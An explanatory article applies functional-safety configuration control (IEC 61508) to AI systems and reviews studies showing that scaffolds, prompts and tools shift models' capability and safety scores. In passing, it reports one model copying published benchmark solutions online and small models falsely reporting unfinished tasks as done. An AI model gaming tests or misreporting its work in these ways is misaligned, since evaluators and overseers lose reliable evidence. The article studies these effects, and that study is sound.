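# Configuration control for AI models whose capability depends on prompts, tools and scaffolding

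## What does a safety certificate cover, and what are the parts of an AI system?

Configuration control means recording exactly which parts make up a product and working out what a change to any part could affect before anyone makes it. Engineers use it where a fault can injure people, as in railway signalling, chemical plants, cranes and aircraft controls. A product passes its safety assessment in one recorded state, and the engineers then either keep it in that state or reopen the assessment when they change it.

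The AI models behind chatbots and automated assistants fit this practice badly. Such a model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called its weights, but a company that deploys it adds written instructions, software tools, document collections and a controlling program. Changing any of these can alter what the whole system can do, or how it behaves, while the weights stay the same. Anyone who declares the system acceptably safe has to define what they assessed and decide which later changes should trigger a new assessment.

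### Functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide standards body, publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software. Its short guide to the standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health (IEC, 2004). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to inputs.

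The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade, a circuit cuts the motor's power and applies a brake. Engineers write two requirements for this. The first describes the safety function, which must stop the blade within one second when the cover rises by 5 mm or more. The second describes the safety integrity, meaning how likely the function is to work when needed. IEC 61508 has four grades of integrity, and the guide assigns the blade the second lowest, SIL 2. A later set of slides, IEC (2022), equates SIL 2 with cutting the risk by a factor of more than 100 and up to 1,000.

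Both requirements apply to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake, in the place where the machine stands. A certified switch doesn't protect anyone if the brake it is wired to is worn. IEC says more generally that nobody can determine functional safety without considering the whole system and the environment it interacts with.

### Configuration management

According to the same guide, safety-related electronics are usually too complex for engineers to test every possible behaviour. Testing remains essential, but the standard also controls how people build and change the software. Part 3 of the standard covers software, and the edition now in force is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Clause 6.2.3 contains its rules on configuration management, most of which can be explained with four terms.

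A *configuration item* is a single part that the developer identifies uniquely and keeps under version control. The clause sets a minimum list of these items, which includes the source code, specifications, design documents, safety analyses, test plans, test results and verification records. It also includes software that the developer brings in from elsewhere and every tool used to create or test the product. Tools belong on the list because a new version of a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a processor can run, may turn unchanged source code into a different product.

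A *baseline* is a recorded, approved configuration against which people compare later changes. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors published by The 61508 Association, an industry group, defines it as the identification of a stable revision of one or more items, open to review and fit to serve as the basis for further work. Developers must set baselines at suitable points and be able to rebuild earlier ones. On release, they must also set aside master copies of the software, its documentation and the version of the data in service, and keep them for as long as the released software operates. The stated purpose is later maintenance and modification, but the copies would also help an investigator who needs to know what was running on the day of an accident.

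*Change control* is the procedure a proposed change must go through before it reaches the product. Someone documents the request, someone analyses its impact, and someone with authority approves or rejects it. The developer records each step and blocks any change that skips one. The 61508 Association advises the approver to consider which hazards the change would remove and which it might introduce. It also expects the plan for a change to cover every copy in operation, including those at different sites.

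The last term, *impact analysis*, matters most for AI. Before making a change, the developer analyzes which parts it affects and which safety activities must be repeated. An article by exida, a functional safety firm, sets out the two central clauses. Clause 7.1.2.9 applies when work at one stage of development calls for a change to something from an earlier stage. The developer must then determine which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities to repeat. Clause 7.5.2.6 applies during integration testing, when engineers run the software and hardware together. For any change to the combined system at that point, the developer must identify all the affected modules and the verification to redo. After release, if a change affects functional safety, the developer must return to an appropriate earlier phase.

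In a note to clause 6.2.3, IEC allows anything from an informal analysis to a rigorous formal one. Whatever its depth, the analysis must produce a list of affected modules and a list of work.

In the blade example, suppose a small program reads the cover switch, and tests show that the blade stops 0.9 seconds after the cover lifts. The switch sometimes sends false signals when the machine vibrates, so an engineer proposes making the program wait 0.2 seconds before acting on a signal. An impact analysis of this small code change follows the signal from the switch through the input module to the brake and finds a total delay of 1.1 seconds, which exceeds the one-second limit. If the engineer shortens the wait to 0.05 seconds, the analysis shows that the engineer must retest the input module, remeasure the stopping time and revalidate the safety function. The display module has no connection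 with the signal, so its earlier test results remain valid.

### What the certificate covers

Independent bodies, rather than the IEC, issue certificates, and the evidence they rely on always concerns a particular revision. The 61508 Association tells assessors to check that integration test results uniquely identify the software revision, the hardware revision and the test environment. For final validation, it asks for a precisely defined configuration or set of configurations. A certificate therefore applies to a specific baseline, not to every version sold under the same product name.

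Once the product departs from the baseline, the certificate still holds for the version that the assessors examined, but it is no longer evidence that the product is safe. The changed product may be just as safe, or safer, but nobody has shown it. An impact analysis can identify which old results still hold and which the developer must obtain again. Without one, the owner must either repeat the whole assessment or trust that nothing important changed.

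There is some evidence that uncontrolled change does harm in ordinary engineering. IEC cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery. Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20 per cent of the incidents. That is only about seven incidents, so the figure is rough. Faulty specifications accounted for 44 per cent, and change control does little for a product that had the wrong requirements from the start. Still, 20 per cent is a large share for a cause that arises only after a product has gone into service.

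The third edition of the standard will probably be published in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on the new Part 3 is due to end on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The text will add requirements on regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work.

The new edition of IEC 61508 covers artificial intelligence only briefly. IEC's (2026) summary of changes to Part 1 describes a clarification of scope and references to external guidance. The draft scope on the British standards body BSI's project page, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides AI software into three technology classes. IEC 61508 would apply to class I as it stands, and to class II together with the extra requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC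 TS 22440. For class III, the draft states only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. The new edition itself probably contains no rule about instructions or tools for an AI model.

### The parts of a deployed AI model

Usually, a developer trains the model and an operator builds a product on it for users. One company can be both, as when a developer sells its own chatbot. The table shows the usual division of labour and typical rates of change, though individual products vary.

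| Part | What it does | Who usually sets it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into output, using numbers that the model learned in training | The developer | With each new version of the model, often every few months |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's input | The operator, or the developer in its own products | Whenever someone edits the text, which can be weekly or daily |
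| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code or handle files | The operator chooses them; outside suppliers often run them | When the operator adds one or a supplier updates one |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents from a search index and adds them to the input | The operator builds the index; anyone who files documents changes its contents | Daily or hourly, for the contents |
| Scaffold | Calls the model repeatedly, passes it tool results and keeps track of the task | The operator, often with a supplier's framework | With ordinary software releases |
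| Inference settings | Control randomness, length of output and the amount of computation per answer | The operator, within the developer's limits; sometimes the user | Possibly with every request |
| Safeguards | Screen inputs and outputs, limit access and monitor use | The developer and the operator, separately | When either of them responds to new misuse or false alarms |
| Environment | Supplies the accounts, files, networks, other programs and people around the system | Nobody sets the whole of it | Continuously |

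The system's *configuration* is all eight parts together. The standard's definitions cover much of it. Part 4 (IEC, 2010) defines software as "programs, procedures, data, rules and any associated documentation" for operating a data processing system. Read plainly, that includes a system prompt and a document index, though the standard's guidance on systems configured by data may or may not suit them. The definition of environment is just as broad and covers every relevant parameter that can affect functional safety in the application, including the operating and legal surroundings. For an operator, someone else's weights look like what the standard calls pre-existing software, an element not developed for the current project. Clause 6.2.3 puts such software under configuration management with the rest.

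The first practical difficulty is that many operators reach the model over a network and never hold a copy of its weights. They can record the developer's version name, but they can't store a master copy, and they can't rebuild the old baseline if the developer withdraws that version. The developer could do both, but it doesn't hold the operator's document index and may know little about the operator's tools.

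### One request through an agent

An agent is a model that a scaffold calls in a loop, so that the system can take several steps towards a task. Suppose the factory with the covered blade has an agent for its maintenance staff. IEC says the standard covers decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, so it could apply to this agent. A technician has just fitted a new switch to the cover of one machine. She asks the agent to tell her what she must test before the machine runs again, and to book the test for tomorrow.

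Her message goes first to the scaffold, which assembles one long text. The text begins with the system prompt, where the factory has written that answers must come from the current manuals and that the agent must never clear a machine for use. The text then describes two tools, a manual search and a calendar, and ends with the technician's message. A classifier, one of the safeguards, screens the text for signs of misuse and lets it pass. The scaffold sends the text to the model along with the inference settings, say low randomness and a cap on length. The weights then produce text one small piece at a time. The first output is only a short structured request to search the manuals for cover switches.

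The model can't run the search itself, so the scaffold recognises the request and runs it. The retrieval system returns three passages from the factory's index, one of which contains the limits of 5 mm and one second. The scaffold adds the passages to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a request for the calendar tool to make a booking. An access limit lets the agent create bookings but not change a machine's status, so the scaffold makes the booking. The agent has now altered its environment, and a colleague may arrange tomorrow's shift around the new entry. On the third call, the model produces the reply. Another classifier screens it, a monitoring system stores a record, and the technician reads her answer.

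The same weights ran three times, on three different texts. If a clerk had replaced the manual that morning with an outdated one that allowed two seconds, the technician would probably have received the wrong limit, even though no programmer had changed the system. If the factory had added a third tool that clears machines for use, and had lifted the access limit to allow this, a mistaken line of output could have returned a dangerous machine to service. The system prompt would still contain the instruction not to do this, but the weights process that instruction as text like any other, so it doesn't block the tool as the access limit did.

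IEC 61508-3 assumes that a developer can identify the item under assessment and trace the effects of a change from one module to the next. Both assumptions are in doubt for a deployed AI system. Several parties hold different pieces of the item, and some of those pieces change by the hour. All the text passes through the same weights, and nobody can yet reliably list which modules within them a change affects.

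## How much does capability change when the weights stay the same?

Whether an operator needs an impact analysis for a new scaffold or a longer system prompt depends on how much such changes affect what a model can do. If the effect were small, an assessor could approve the weights once and give the rest little attention. Researchers have tested this by changing the program around the model while keeping the weights and the tasks the same. Their results range from no detectable difference to a gap of 80 percentage points.

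Nearly all of these studies use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each answer. The score is usually the share of tasks the system solves. Scores vary partly by chance, because a model can produce a different output each time it runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged system differed by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an AI agent to fix. A gap of that size between two scaffolds may therefore be due to chance.

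### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models and registered predictions before collecting data. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, and gave every pairing of model and scaffold three attempts at each question.

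The ReAct scaffold is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has separate roles for dividing the task into parts, carrying them out with tools and reviewing progress. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% correctly with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were 6 points apart on the same questions.

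Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's three models fit that prediction on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the largest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold the most. In a statistical test over both difficulty levels, scaffold effects varied by model, but not in the predicted direction.

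The 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points, but excluding them is reasonable because the fault mostly hit the two structured scaffolds. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so the gap combines a change of scaffold with a change of tools. This matters little for whether configuration affects capability, but it makes it harder to tell which item to control. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, provides cleaner evidence of the scaffold's effect. It scored 22.6% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, clearly less than with planner-actor-rater, which had the same tools.

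### What a model remembers between moves

The largest gap is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score reflects how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, with two scaffolds. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, an inference setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

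| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scaffolds differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses the history when the conversation grows long so the model can keep using earlier work. The best run cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness.

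OpenAI had described the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold retained its reasoning and condensed the history. The official scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later test on games outside the public set supports its explanation.

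Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two can be misleading. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so part of the apparent gain came from the scaffold rather than the new weights.

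An assessor who tested Astra at low effort with the Standard harness would have recorded 17.5%. An operator could then have switched scaffolds and scored 98.0% with the same weights and effort setting. If the games had been a proxy for a dangerous skill, the first result would have been almost useless as evidence about the system with the new scaffold.

Much smaller edits can also change scores on these games. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed one instruction in an agent's prompts to encourage the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple control program then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, the average ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the same edit slightly raised some scores and slightly lowered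 others. The altered agent used more computation on the games, so some of the gain may have come from working longer rather than from better guidance.

Rodionov also moved one rule from text into code. The agent's instructions already explained when to reset a lost game, but the model had to start the reset itself. Once the control program did the resetting, the agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap with an agent built specially for these games, even though the model had gained no new information. As with the access limit on the factory's maintenance agent, a rule enforced by the scaffold can have a different effect from the same rule written in the prompt.

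### Small effects in software repair

Studies of software repair have found much less change in capability. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models through three scaffolds on 642 repair tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit.

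| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the choice of scaffold hardly mattered. Dan and colleagues also broke down the variance in outcomes between attempts. The task accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for another 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task.

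Changing the scaffold affected token use more than success, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each task it solved with Pi, and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about the same number with every scaffold.

Liu and Han provide the most careful evidence on this side, because they reran unchanged systems to measure how much results varied by chance. They tested seven models with three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same system changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did swapping the scaffold. Swapping the model changed 26%. Swapping the scaffold also changed which files the agents edited about as much as a rerun did.

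On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han's data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model. They also tested changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal score on the 45 hardest tasks when they removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, or used an older release of the scaffold. Liu and Han cite similar findings by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, though token use nearly doubled.

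Even so, Liu and Han found exceptions in both directions. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds on the larger set. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. With a set as small as 45 tasks, their method would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time.

Older and less controlled comparisons on software repair show much wider ranges. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Liu and Han describe work by Zheng and colleagues in which scores for one fixed model spanned 27.4 points across five scaffolds. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. This gap probably reflects the poor connection more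 than the scaffold's design, but an operator can make the same mistake, and fixing it would raise capability just as sharply.

### When the ranking of models changes

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 configurations covering five models, six scaffolds and three benchmarks of computer work. With a scaffold called OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 difficult command-line tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31, which put Claude 8 percentage points ahead. With another scaffold, Pi, Claude solved 19 of the same tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 38, which put Claude 30 percentage points behind.

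Each system made only one counted attempt per task, so chance could account for some of this. A rerun might erase Claude's five-task lead with OpenHands. The drop from 36 to 19 is harder to attribute to chance. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes here, as they did for Liu and Han on other tasks, about eight tasks would change in total, whereas Claude lost a net 17. The scaffolds also differed in tools and limits, so the study can't show which part of the scaffold caused the loss.

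GPT-6 Astra did better with the cheaper of two scaffolds. On the same tasks, it scored 60% with Pi at $4.66 per task and 52% with DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94 per task.

Model rankings can change even without an agent. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compares 12 models under 26 test configurations that differ in details such as the format of the answer options and the method for scoring them. Two models win 24 of the 26 configurations between them, often by wide margins, and two others win one each.

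Starace cites a study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed, but the order of the systems stayed stable. The stable order may reassure a buyer who only wants to know which system is better. It doesn't help an assessor whose safety limit is an absolute level of capability, since every model could pass that limit without any change in the order.

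### How a scaffold adds capability

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attributes an agent's performance partly to its scaffold, which controls what the model sees, what it can do, what it stores and how its work is checked. Changing any of these can raise capability while the weights stay the same.

Memory is the clearest example of how a scaffold can change capability. A model can work out the rules of a game on one move, but its weights don't change as a result, so the discovery is lost unless something outside the weights stores it. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show the effect of a scaffold that discards the model's earlier reasoning.

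A scaffold can also return errors that the model can use. Li and colleagues describe two runs in which Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. In both, it ran an image editor with a script that left the editor waiting forever. In the run on Pi, which had no default time limit on commands, the model received no further output and the task ran out of time after 40 minutes. In the other run, the scaffold openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then found its mistake, checked the image and passed, which it had the skill to do on Pi as well.

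Across the ten pairs of runs that Li and colleagues examined in detail, the model itself started 180 of 192 responses to signs of failure. The scaffold mostly delivered those signs to the model. Starace's data on the harder GAIA questions are consistent with this. After a tool error, systems reached a correct answer in 57% of attempts with planner-actor-rater and 38% with ReAct, though the study does not establish why.

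Small models benefit from outside checks. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, describe a scaffold they built for models small enough to run on a laptop. These models often report finishing a task when the file they were supposed to write doesn't exist. Mingbird inspects the working directory and rejects such reports. A model with about two billion weights scored 0.82 of the available credit with Mingbird and 0.27 with the best of three other scaffolds. Wang and Huang designed this comparison themselves, so the result calls for caution. In a narrower test they ran on 18 new tasks, switching off most of the completion checks lowered the score by 0.15, and adding an instruction to make the same checks to the task text did not make up the difference.

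Decomposition splits a task into parts so that a model can handle one manageable step at a time. A scaffold can combine it with search, in which the system tries several routes and drops the ones that fail. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why this can let a model compute things it could not compute alone.

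Their example is a network of points joined by one-way links. The task is to determine whether any route leads from a starting point to a destination. The model answers only one kind of question, which is whether a link runs from one given point to another. The scaffold does the rest:

1. It records the starting point as visited and puts it in a queue.
2. It takes the next point from the queue and asks the model about each possible link from there.
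3. It adds every newly found point to the visited list and to the queue.
4. It stops when it finds the destination or when the queue is empty.

For a network of 100 points, this takes at most about 10,000 questions, and each is as simple as looking up an entry in a table.

Without the scaffold, the model would have to answer from a description of the whole network. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about size and numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This remains true if the model first writes out some reasoning, as long as the reasoning's length grows only with the logarithm of the input size. The route problem is one of the hardest in another class, called NL, and most specialists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such model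 can solve the route problem for every network on its own, whatever its training, but a model that can only look up links can solve it with a scaffold.

The proof does not apply to models that write long chains of reasoning, as many current ones do. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, Gai and colleagues found that a model with a long enough chain could match and eventually beat a model with a shorter chain and a search scaffold. So an inference setting that allows more reasoning can sometimes replace a scaffold, and capability can still rise if an operator controls the scaffold but not that setting.

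They also tested a model with 1.7 billion weights on competition mathematics. The scaffold called the model 85 times, first to collect independent solutions and then to combine them in stages, and reached 43.6% accuracy. When the researchers trained the same model on records of the scaffold's work and asked for an answer in one pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. On this task, the scaffold raised accuracy roughly as much as doubling the model's size.

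### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies express their results, because a share of variance sounds much smaller than the gap in scores it describes. If a system passes a fraction *p* of its tasks, the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a model passes 84% of tasks with one scaffold and 56% with another, like the best and worst scores for Opus 4.7 on GAIA. The average is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each score is 14 points from the average, so the difference between scaffolds contributes 0.14² = 0.0196. The scaffold therefore accounts for only about 9% of the variance, even though changing it moves the score by 28 points.

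By the same arithmetic, the 0.29% share in SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the average pass rate was about 94%, corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.3 points between scaffolds. That effect is small, but it is an average over three models, and the gap for Inkling was 7.5 points. The model's own share was only 2.65%, but that does not mean an operator can replace the model without checking.

The scores were also close to the maximum. A system that solves 96% of its tasks can gain at most 4 percentage points from a better scaffold. Starace's harder questions and the command-line tasks left far more room for improvement.

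Benchmarks also differ in the help a model needs. In ARC-AGI-3, a model learns the rules from its own earlier moves, so losing its record of them greatly hurts its performance. In software repair, much of the necessary information stays in the files, and a model that loses track of something can open the file again. This is probably one reason a bare command line works so well for software repair.

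Both of the main software repair studies also cut off the agents' internet access to stop them from copying published solutions. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied such solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of these after they blocked the source. But without internet access, the scaffolds in these studies can't differ in web access, so an operator can't use the results to predict what would happen if a new scaffold gave an offline agent a web browser.

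Training explains some of the remaining differences. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained from step to step, so a scaffold that discards it runs them in conditions they weren't trained in. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained further on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without that training varied far less. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, which could make scaffolds less important in general but a mismatch between model and scaffold more harmful.

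A model does not always score highest with its developer's own scaffold. Li and colleagues found that Claude got its highest score with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks and with OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra did not get its highest score with OpenAI's Codex on any of the three.

The evidence is mixed on whether these effects fade as models improve. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Under a lenient pass mark, stronger models' results vary much less between scaffolds (the correlation between model strength and variation is −0.73). When only full marks count as a pass, that relation disappears (+0.16). Stronger models may do most of a task with any scaffold but still need a particular one to finish it.

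A benchmark average therefore can't show that a scaffold change is minor for a particular model and task. A change that looks trivial in a list of changes may also have a large effect. When Liu and Han investigated why Qwen3.8-27B did so badly with OpenCode, the evidence pointed to the limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended at the limit, 33 failed.

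## Does safe behaviour survive a change of prompt, tools or scaffold?

The software repair and turn-based game benchmarks measure capability, which is what a system can do. Many safety conclusions depend instead on behaviour, which is what it tends to do. The factory's maintenance agent is capable of booking a test, but whether it goes along with a technician who wants to skip the test is a matter of behaviour. One successful run is enough to show that a system can do something, but a tendency has to be measured as a rate over many runs.

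An assessor can argue that a system is safe because it can't do a certain kind of harm, or because it can but reliably doesn't. A better scaffold can undermine the first argument by adding capability. The second can fail even when capability stays the same, if the model refuses a request in one setting and complies with it in another.

### Six models and three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how well safety scores carry over from a bare model to a scaffolded one. He registered his hypotheses and main analyses in advance, then gave six models 2,617 test items, both directly and through each of three scaffolds. This produced 62,808 answers, of which he analysed 60,112.

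The items come from four sets of tests. BBQ tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, and the right reply is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A combined set from XSTest and OR-Bench mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, to test whether the model refuses only the harmful ones. The last set measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. In these items, a user describes their views and then asks for the model's opinion.

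One scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covered only the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, and separate calls ("workers") each answered one without seeing the rest. A final call then received the original question and the workers' answers and chose the final answer.

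The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both scaffolds counted as equivalent to asking directly under a 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance, which is a stronger result than failing to detect a difference. With map-reduce the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

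A program scored about 81% of the answers by matching them to a key. Another AI model judged the rest, after a cleaning step meant to remove any trace of which model or scaffold had produced each answer.

### The missing answer options

Three of the four sets are multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer choices before the question reached the workers. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, the list of choices appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. Without the choices, the workers were answering an open question, and the final call had to fit their answers to a list they had not been given.

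To measure how much the missing options mattered, he gave them back to the workers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, recovering about 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4 Maverick.

Gringras attributed 40% to 89% of the fall to the change of format and the rest to a genuine effect on alignment in the first version of the preprint, from February 2026, but dropped that split in the October revision. The added text also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction might help by itself. Losing the options probably explains much of the fall for four of the models, but its exact share is unknown.

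Whether the fall counts as a measurement error also depends on the product. If a chatbot's users never give it a list of options, its operator learns little from a test in which the list is lost. But an insurer's agent might have to choose between paying a claim, rejecting it and referring it to a person. If the scaffold drops the third choice from the workers' instructions, that is a real fault, and the test would have caught it.

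Question format changes scores even when no scaffold drops information. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 matched items, once as multiple choice and once as open questions.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
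| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so each difference reflects changes in both the question format and the marking. On sycophancy, these changes together altered which model came first. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple-choice questions, while Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open questions.

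Scoring rules also affect the results. On the multiple-choice sets, Opus lost 14.7 points under map-reduce when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 10.7 when he left them out. A cruder method that detected refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

An operator can't use an old score from direct multiple-choice questions as the baseline for a new agent tested with open-ended questions. A gap of 5 to 20 points could appear between the two scores even if behaviour hasn't changed. The assessor has to run the old configuration through the new test as well, and check that the new scaffold delivers the test to the model intact.

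The study had a configuration problem of its own. Gringras discarded 2,000 sycophancy records that were labelled Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The February version still included them. The mistake would have been very hard to find without a record of which model had served each answer.

### What the averages hide

The pooled results combine models that reacted very differently. The scaffold columns below show the change in points from each model's direct rate across all the tests. The last two columns cover only sycophancy.

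| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Resists sycophancy, direct | Resists sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no valid data | no valid data |
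| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy rate by only 0.4 points, although Opus got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better on the same items. Those two changes nearly cancel in the pooled rate, but an operator who runs Opus gets the full loss.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions, some of which repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. This happened in about half of Opus's cases, and Opus resisted sycophancy in 18.7% of those and 46.0% of the rest. It happened in only about a quarter of Llama 4's cases, and the corresponding rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. He made this comparison after seeing the data, and the items in the two groups may differ in other ways, so the repetition is only a possible cause.

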